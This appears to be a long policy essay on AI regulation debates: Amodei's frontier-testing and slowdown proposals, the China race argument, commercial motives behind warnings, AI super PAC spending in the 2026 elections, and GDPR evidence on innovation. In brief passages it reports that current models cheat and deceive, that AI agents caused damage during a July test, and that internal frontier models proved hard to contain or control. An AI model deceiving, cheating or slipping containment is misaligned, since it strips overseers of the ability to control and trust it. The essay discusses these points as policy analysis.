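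Lord Holmes of Richmond, a British peer, argues that there is no need to choose between innovation and regulation. He says people won't take up AI they don't trust, and that clear rules help investors and developers as well as the public because everyone knows what the law requires. He is also promoting his own legislation, a bill to create a national AI authority that he has introduced twice and Parliament hasn't passed.

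It is less clear which rules would earn that trust. The tests that Amodei proposes for frontier models cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. A hospital that worries about wrong diagnoses learns almost nothing from a certificate that a model won't help anyone build a weapon. Legal liability is more relevant to its concerns. In November Amodei opposed any weakening of liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants AI companies to answer for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with every AI law. A customer who could sue would have more reason to risk buying. The trust argument therefore supports liability and ordinary product standards better than it supports the frontier rules that dominate the dispute.

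### What an accident could cost

Three Mile Island shows how much an accident can harm an industry, but Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer parallel because the United States lost ground to a foreign competitor. Boeing rushed the plane's development to keep up with its European rival, Airbus, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China's regulator was the first to ground the model, and the FAA followed within days and kept it grounded for 20 months. The crashes and grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, and in 2019 Airbus overtook it as the world's largest planemaker.

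People kept flying, however, while many countries turned against nuclear power as a whole. One likely reason is that regulators could identify the faulty aircraft model and ground it without grounding the others. If a government could do the same with AI, it might confine the damage to the company that caused it. Otherwise, customers who hear that "an AI" has shut down a power grid may avoid all AI products, including those from careful companies. Amodei seems to have this in mind when he asks every frontier company to act as if the July attack had happened to it.

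The argument has limits. Nobody knows how likely a serious AI accident is, so nobody can show that caution costs less. Caution in one country also can't prevent an accident in another. The July attack didn't stop Anthropic and OpenAI from preparing to sell shares at enormous valuations, so investors, at least, can tolerate a small accident. But people can accept the argument without believing that AI threatens human extinction, and so could a company that cares only about its sales.

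### Testing before release

Until 2026, Amodei mostly asked for disclosure, and Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei writes that he went no further because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so an early law risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the real problems. The critics at CSIS and ITIF make a similar argument. Amodei came to support binding rules after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability convinced him that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

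His June proposal takes the FAA as its model:

- A qualified third party tests every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, in the four areas already named.
- The government can block a model's release, or reverse it, if the tests show an unacceptable risk. The power covers only those four areas, with protections against political favoritism.
- Either a government agency or private inspectors whom the government licenses can do the testing.
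- Developers must protect their models against theft and promptly report safety incidents.

Amodei wants strict checks on the most powerful models and a faster path for some of what people make with them. He worries that drug regulators will move too slowly for the medicines AI helps to discover, and he would let them accept computer simulations in place of some experiments. Andrew Ng takes nearly the opposite view and would regulate the uses of AI but leave its development alone. They differ because they expect harm to arise at different stages. Fraud requires someone to use a model, but the July agents did damage during a test, before OpenAI had sold them to anyone.

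The FAA had certified the 737 MAX, which makes the plane an awkward precedent for a proposal modeled on the FAA. Testing protects the public only if the tester is skilled and independent enough to fail a product that its maker badly wants to sell.

### The slowdown Amodei asked for

By September Amodei no longer thought that testing was enough. He cited the July attack and AI's role in building its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He said this had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. Tests that take months are less useful if a more capable model is ready before they finish.

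He asks for time, believing that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies spend it on alignment. Current models cheat and deceive often enough to give researchers plenty to study. He also thinks companies can gain this time without losing commercial advantage or the American lead, as long as they slow down together.

Amodei compares the outside evaluators in the first step of his plan to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, finds the comparison misleading. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that banks admit supervisors because the law makes them, and that banks face heavy fines if they misbehave. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside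 Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and an evaluator who is paid the same with money from Anthropic's own backers isn't independent. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until both companies collapsed.

This objection is strong against a voluntary scheme, such as the White House accord of 29 September, but weaker against a legal duty. Amodei wanted such a duty for other companies from the start, and he put it at the center of the statute he proposed in November. By then, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Even under a law, somebody would have to settle the question of pay.

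His second step, an agreed limit on the rate of progress, was vague when he proposed it. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Anton Leicht and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, asked what would count as going slower. It could mean a limit on what models can do, on the computing power used for research, or on the share of a company's resources that goes into new models rather than existing ones. They observed that the industry had agreed on none of these and that the science of checking compliance was at an early stage.

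In November Amodei gave a more definite answer, proposing a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors an outright pause, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Those are midpoints of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's own model of how fast AI will improve. Still, they suggest that one of the main proposals would slow American AI development by months rather than years, which is why people who expect alignment to take many years find it inadequate.

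### Whether a company should slow down by itself

Paul Barrett, who writes on technology policy, says that if Amodei believes AI companies must go slower, he should slow his own. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) argues that by calling for national and global rules, executives draw attention away from what they could do tomorrow, such as testing experimental models in ways that keep them out of other companies' servers. Barrett also wants Congress to act, but he doesn't see why Anthropic should wait for it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it hasn't been strong enough to make Anthropic delay its share offering.

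Anthropic, Amodei's company, said that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public deliberation that is missing. Amodei adds that a leading company has more power to pull others toward good practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field and that a company can exert some of this influence from second place. Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants far more caution, concludes that this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are too low.

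Anthropic's answer shows that slowing down alone has a small effect, not that it has none. If the leading company stops, the most advanced models start improving again once the runner-up catches up, so the pause delays them by about the length of the company's lead. The company also keeps first place until then. Amodei applies this reasoning to the United States, which he says can safely slow down by as much as it leads China. By the same logic, Anthropic could slow down by as much as it leads OpenAI.

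Anthropic has made a start. In November Amodei committed the company to trying a 14-day waiting period and to delaying one pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would postpone the automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the period of fastest progress. The six-week delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. These short delays support Anthropic's claim that companies need to act together. They also suggest that the company could follow Barrett's advice a good deal further without giving up much.

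### The condition about China

Amodei's third step is to seek an agreement with China. Until there is one, he says in a passage Shultz quotes, any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, above all China. If the United States slows by more than that, Amodei warns, Chinese projects will pull ahead, run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid and, if they survive, be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He cites Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as agreeing that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

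He therefore wants to lengthen the lead while using some of it for safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to refuse China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. He also wants to stop foreign companies from training their models on the output of American ones without permission, which is called distillation. Shultz calls that a commercial concern presented as a matter of national security, and Anthropic does compete with the companies it would restrain.

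The reasoning holds if the lead is real and as valuable as Amodei says. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how that danger would arise. A country could have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and trained soldiers to turn it into a fleet of drones. Bauschard also warns that if Chinese leaders came to believe an American advantage was about to become permanent, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI before that happened.

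China's first response partly confirmed this worry. The foreign ministry dismissed the call for a slower pace as fearmongering, and the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. A Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan objected that Amodei says a slowdown will need China's cooperation while openly seeking to hold China back. Leicht and Singer think the refusal reflects current relations and could soften once Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

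At least one Chinese engineer reasons much as his American counterparts do. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that AI would probably match his specialist skills within a year. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he keeps working on it because other companies would go on without him and because he doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Amodei likewise uses the threat of China to explain why Anthropic can't stop. The race narrative gives people on the other side a reason to hurry, even when the person telling it wants everyone to slow down.

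Some of those who fear AI most would have the United States pause before China agrees to do the same. Lifland's group thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any lead over China, so it sees no substitute for an international agreement. It wants the United States to pause first partly to convince Beijing that Washington is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause unworkable and prefers to negotiate while the United States is ahead. In November he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline on which the American and Chinese governments could report AI incidents to each other. The hotline would not require either country to slow down.

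## The charge that commercial interest shapes the talk

Most people who argue about AI in public would gain from being believed. Jensen Huang sells chips, Dario Amodei sells access to models, and campaign groups raise money from people who share their worries. Critics accuse companies of talking about China to avoid rules, or of talking about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful and to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. These critics tend to make whichever accusation suits them and often reject the other.

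### China as an argument against rules

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used China this way in April 2018, when senators were questioning him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that he warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies and said that America would fall behind them if it restricted work on facial recognition. In the same answer, though, he accepted that companies should get special consent before using the technology.

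His notes, which a news photographer photographed, were blunter. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, quotes the line he had prepared in case a senator proposed splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Facebook shut down its facial recognition system anyway in November 2021, after paying $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over it, and was willing to accept whatever effect the shutdown had on America's position against China.

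Other companies used the same argument against antitrust law. In 2021 an industry lobby whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook warned in a paper that four competition bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defense and intelligence officials then sent Congress a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. China was meanwhile tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Now Institute researchers call this awkward for anyone who claims that America couldn't safely do the same.

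A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them, and nothing he said suggests that competition with China was the deciding reason.

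In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about a race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". He later claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centers. Several months after that, President Trump wrote about a conspiracy that he said pleased only China.

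When the White House asked for ideas for its 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent a submission that mentions China more than 30 times, in support of every proposal. The proposals included faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by government, and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use such work and American ones couldn't, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that as early as 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

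Companies have used the competitiveness argument to support requests that have little in common. Some would plausibly help the country. American AI development needs electricity, for example, and faster permits would make it available sooner. A copyright exemption would also transfer money from authors and publishers to AI companies, even if China had no AI industry. The argument deserves most suspicion when a request would certainly benefit the company but would help the country only if several other things also happened.

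People who feared advanced AI also invoked the race with China, as companies that want fewer rules do, but they used it to justify controls on chip exports under President Biden. Several of the institutions that influenced those controls had received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder and supports the center where the article's author works. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links with Anthropic. Transformer discloses all this. Its funders' concern about catastrophic risk gives it a reason to be hard on companies that fight safety rules, but the article also criticizes Amodei and research groups that the foundation funds, which makes it more believable.

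### Nvidia's interest in two countries

Nvidia would lose sales if American companies slowed down, and it loses sales when the US government stops it from supplying Chinese ones. In May 2025 Huang said the Chinese market for AI chips would soon be worth about $50 billion a year and that missing it would be a "tremendous loss". The government had just blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. Trump later reversed the block, and in December 2025 agreed to let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

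Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips because a ban would only encourage China to make its own. Huawei has built up its chip business since the controls began, which lends the argument some weight. But the argument works only if the race is mainly about market share. If the first country to build superintelligent AI could dominate all the others, selling its rival the chips to do so would be reckless.

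Huang therefore has a second commercial reason to doubt the most dramatic forecasts. A president who believed them would have a stronger case for keeping Nvidia out of China, as well as for slowing its American customers. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since chip controls hold back the Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. Huang and Amodei both start from a contest with China, but Huang concludes that America should sell chips there while Amodei opposes the sales, and each position benefits the man's own company.

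### What the money did in the 2026 elections

Investors and executives put the largest sums into super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By late September, AI developers and a few wealthy individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that needn't name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, says the donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that industry's strategy as building up a huge fund, then using it to punish candidates who favor regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties.

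Leading the Future was the first big AI political committee. Fortune (2025) reported at the committee's launch that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were backing it with $100 million, and its founders promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent vast sums against regulation. Anthropic's gifts later reached $40 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic forbade the nonprofit to use its money on elections, but a gift for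 one purpose can free other donors' money for another. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought the spending was mainly meant to show other politicians what happens to someone who takes a side on AI rules. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future didn't celebrate in public, and one supporter of regulation took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the result, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The same week, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican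 whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate after attacking AI money.

Some of the advertisements had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from a branch of Leading the Future that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" without mentioning AI. Another branch told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA". Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found such contradictions in a study of more than 300 online campaigns. The advertisers evidently didn't expect light regulation of AI to win votes, whatever the donors believe about China or innovation.

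By the general election, the networks had become more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Leading the Future's general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Among candidates in competitive races, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

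Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorts the spenders into three camps:

| Committees | Where the money came from | What they want | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won in Florida's 25th District and in safe seats |
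| Public First network | Amodei and Anthropic researchers, among others; Anthropic funds the related nonprofit | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Politicians who refuse the AI industry's money | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The results reflect party more than AI. Democrats gained over 40 House seats, and nine of the ten defeated candidates in the last row were Republicans. Public First's record also divides by party, although it presumably chose its Republicans as carefully as its Democrats. In Florida's 25th District, its Republican lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, which spent less than a third as much. Gage says that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered, but that omits its win in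 this district.

Committees that want more AI regulation spent more on federal candidates than those that want light regulation. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, counts $44.4 million from the first group and $27.9 million from the second. Another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, gives a total of $79 million. Leading the Future had raised far more than it spent on these candidates, and it finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Some of the rest went to state politics, including a committee supporting a candidate for governor of Florida. But much of the money spent by the side that wants more regulation came from people at an AI company, which is evidence against the view that industry money supports only deregulation. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

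### Fear as a way to obtain favorable rules

The accusation that fear is a business strategy came from the White House in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay comparing advanced AI to a mysterious creature and saying he was afraid of it. Sacks replied on social media that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, and Transformer lists Meta, Amazon and xAI among his investments.

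Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, the disclosure law Anthropic had supported that year, placed its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small companies were exempt from those duties.

The exemption counters Sacks's claim about start-ups, but not a weaker version of the charge. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which Anthropic was already doing. A company that gets its own practices written into law pays almost nothing to comply, while a large competitor with different practices has to change. A start-up also becomes subject to the requirements when it grows past the threshold, just as it becomes a threat to the leaders. Amodei's later proposals would cost a challenger much more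 than disclosure does.

Huang offered a different theory in September 2026, when he said that people with end-of-the-world stories "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He said he didn't know what the reasons were, but Hong reports that he suggested one in the same interview: "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver fits that theory. So does OpenAI's 2025 submission, in which the company asked for relief from hundreds of state AI bills, though it cited China, not catastrophe, to justify the request. Amodei's November essay fits the theory badly, because in it he opposed any weakening of AI companies' legal liability.

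### Doom as marketing

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2023 that executives who warn about their own technology are also advertising its power to customers. His article appeared days after the open letter that called for a six-month pause. In his account, a manager who hears that AI is about to transform every industry, perhaps dangerously, will worry about being left without it. The warning also attracts attention that the company would otherwise have to pay for, and it presents the company as the responsible guardian of something immense.

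An early example came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The caution may have been sincere, but it was also excellent publicity, as newspapers around the world covered a model that was "too dangerous to release" and OpenAI became much better known. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

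Merchant's account explains warnings about jobs better than warnings about extinction. An employer who hears that AI could do half of entry-level office work may see a way to cut the wage bill. A warning that AI might kill everyone gives customers no obvious reason to buy it, and Huang believes that such talk drives them away. He and Merchant could both be partly right if the same warning attracts investors and large corporate buyers while repelling the public. But it would then hurt a company that needs public goodwill to get permission to build data centers or to sell consumer subscriptions.

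*Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from AI Now, argues that talk of a race with China and talk of catastrophe both help large firms. It calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If a machine that can cure every disease or end the human race is about to arrive, privacy, wages, pollution and market power look minor, and the few companies able to build the machine look indispensable. Talk of a race makes those companies seem like national assets that it would be unpatriotic to regulate, while talk of catastrophe makes them seem like the only people competent to prevent it.

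AI Now's theory that alarm and reassurance both serve the industry is a fair description of how attention can shift. The exchange of September 2026 partly supports it, since the president and the heads of the AI companies discussed extinction for two weeks and ended with an accord among six large companies. But the theory doesn't easily explain why leaders of those companies would spend tens of millions of dollars opposing each other. AI Now also has its own stake, because it wants antitrust enforcement and privacy law at the top of the agenda, and both accusations help to put them there.

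### What a motive can show

A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. For example, Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that let the US Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Its smaller competitors opposed the law and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because restrictions on advertising would protect the bestselling brand from challengers. They were probably right about the motive, but cigarettes killed people, and a rule that suited Philip Morris could still be a good one.

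The idea that machines might escape human control is also much older than the companies that now talk about it. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, had no AI model to sell when he said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Whether he was right doesn't depend on why Anthropic repeats the idea in 2026.

Anyone who dismisses every speaker with a commercial interest has to dismiss people on both sides. Nvidia profits when more AI is built, so it benefits from calm about the risks. OpenAI sells to hundreds of millions of consumers, whom alarming talk might put off, but it also benefits from appearing close to something momentous. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, some of which will pay more for a supplier with a reputation for caution, but a real slowdown would limit the revenue that a $2 trillion valuation depends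 on. With interests this mixed, a critic can find a commercial motive for almost anything an executive says, and could have found one just as easily for the opposite statement, so we don't learn much from finding one.

Motive matters most when outsiders have to take a speaker's word. Amodei says that AI's role in building its successors has sharply accelerated progress, and his evidence comes largely from inside Anthropic, so his interests affect how far anyone should trust it. They matter much less for the July attack on Hugging Face, which the evaluators at METR investigated separately. Huang's figure of 0 percent rests only on his judgment, so his interests count fully. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Huang made one when he said that companies should close laboratories they can't contain, because those laboratories are among his best customers.

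### Signs of sincerity

Since almost everyone has a motive, what people do is more informative than what they stand to gain. Three kinds of behavior would help to show whether speakers believe what they say:

- **They bear costs.** People who fear a danger give up money, position or market share because of it. Someone who describes a catastrophe and changes nothing is either insincere or has a good explanation.
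- **They support rules that bind themselves.** It counts for more if the rule would hurt the speaker at least as much as competitors, and if the support survives once a specific bill is close to passing.
- **They say the same in private.** Emails, internal debates and court records that match the public statements suggest belief. A gap in either direction suggests that somebody is managing an audience.

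Passing these tests shows only that a person means it. Plenty of people have sincerely believed in dangers that never came.

Individuals have borne the clearest costs. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take them. He now runs the AI Futures Project. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a post at Google. According to Gage, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own money to an allied group in the New York race, on the opposite side from OpenAI's president.

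Anthropic has made some decisions that hurt its business. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which one of its executives told the *Financial Times* would reduce its revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Neither decision fully meets the test, however. Cutting off Chinese customers also made it harder for competitors to copy Anthropic's models, and the dispute with the Pentagon was about how people use AI rather than about AI escaping control. The closest Anthropic has come to a sacrifice made out of fear of catastrophe is the six-week delay to one training run, which is small. By this test, Anthropic is more credible than its critics allow, though its actions suggest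 less alarm than its chief executive expresses.

OpenAI does worst on support for binding rules. A month after Altman asked senators for licensing in 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act so that its general-purpose models wouldn't automatically count as high-risk. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and the next year Altman turned against licensing too. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but he has tended to support rules most strongly when no specific rule was about to apply to OpenAI.

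Anthropic's record is more consistent but not perfect. It asked California's legislators to soften SB 1047 by removing penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, it said only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It supported SB 53 outright. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would most burden the companies with the most capable new models, including his own.

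Nvidia opposes export controls, the rules that bind it most directly. Huang supports safety auditors, but they would put little burden on Nvidia because they would inspect its customers. The donors to Leading the Future say they want one set of national rules instead of many state ones. They could show they mean it by backing a national bill that imposes real duties. Their campaign spent most of its money for or against individual candidates, which does not show whether they do.

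The strongest evidence against the marketing theory comes from private statements. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had no product to advertise and no reason to expect the email to be published, so the fear was probably real. The email also contained an early form of the excuse for racing, with Google as the rival instead of China.

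On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. It said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, others said training should stop, and some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back.

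That report supports Jacob Coxon's claim that people inside the companies are more afraid than they sound. If the fear were mainly advertising, we would expect people to express it more strongly in public than in private, and the reverse seems to be true. A cynic can reply that the best advertisement is a story about secret models too powerful to release, as with GPT-2. But OpenAI released GPT-2 nine months later. If the companies hold these models back for long, they will lose sales that publicity can't make up for. If they release them soon without fixing the problems, the cynic's case will be much stronger.

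The planned share offerings sharpen the comparison, because investors will pay more for a company that seems to have extraordinary technology and less for one that may not be able to sell it. Employees who tell a reporter that their company's best models are unsafe are therefore risking the value of shares that many of them own, just before they can sell them. American law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in its offering documents, so an executive can't safely describe a danger as grave in an essay and leave it out of a prospectus. But lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk, so a mention of catastrophe in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company believes in it. The companies will find it harder to fake how they spend the money they raise, including how much goes to alignment research rather than more chips.

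## Whether rules slow a national AI industry

Critics of alarm claim that AI rules hold back the country that passes them. Economists can test this claim, but most AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law on personal data. Economists have linked it to fewer investment deals and fewer new products, especially at small companies.

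### What the GDPR did to apps

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, even from abroad, must have a legal basis such as consent, state its purpose in advance and document what it does with the data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2 percent. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly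 as much, so some of the missing apps would probably have been popular. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of those apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to be updated for newer versions of Android, and it then carried out the first large removal of apps in the store's ten years. On a single day in March 2018, more than a month before the law applied, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, similar to its losses before.

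This reply badly weakens the finding that a third of apps left because of the GDPR. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out did not affect. But the law covers any app with users in the EU, so the economists had no unaffected apps to compare with. If developers around the world were losing interest in making new apps anyway, the economists would have mistaken the resulting decline for an effect of the GDPR.

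Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence of the law's effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so the true shares may be higher.

### What it did to investment

Start-ups that need outside money are easier to study, because American ones can serve as a comparison. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) subtracted the change in American venture deals after the law from the change in European deals over the same period, so that anything affecting both places equally would cancel out. This method is called difference-in-differences. Their data run from January 2014 to April 2019.

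After the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect, European start-ups made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS. The relative drop was about 31 percent for companies that depended heavily on data and 30.3 percent for those up to three years old. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

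Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, but more slowly than in America, so these figures don't mean that European deals fell by a quarter. If American investment boomed for some other reason, the method would also count the resulting gap as harm from the GDPR, although the similar result for the rest of the world makes this explanation less likely. The data end less than a year after enforcement began, and the effects were larger in the first six months than in the rest of that period.

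*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by two of the same economists, deals with part of the problem by also comparing data-heavy industries with other industries in each region. It found a 19.2 percent relative decline in European deals that involved American investors and no European ones. American investors also led fewer deals, which could hurt a young AI company more than the lost money, because a lead investor often brings advice and contacts.

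### The GDPR as a guide to AI rules

Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reviewed the research expecting to find modest effects at most and concluded that the law was doing significant harm to innovation. But most estimates of that harm are small. German companies' sales of entirely new kinds of products fell by 0.9 percent, while sales of smaller improvements rose by 1.8 percent. European companies' AI patents fell by 1.1 percent. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a paper from the French regulator that enforces the law, cites a 2.1 percent fall in technology companies' profits and no fall in their sales.

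Most of these estimates stop around 2021, and the effects may have grown since. In 2024, 52 percent of German companies told Bitkom, a trade association, that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34 percent a year or two earlier. Bitkom lobbies on the subject and companies often complain about rules, but neither would explain the increase.

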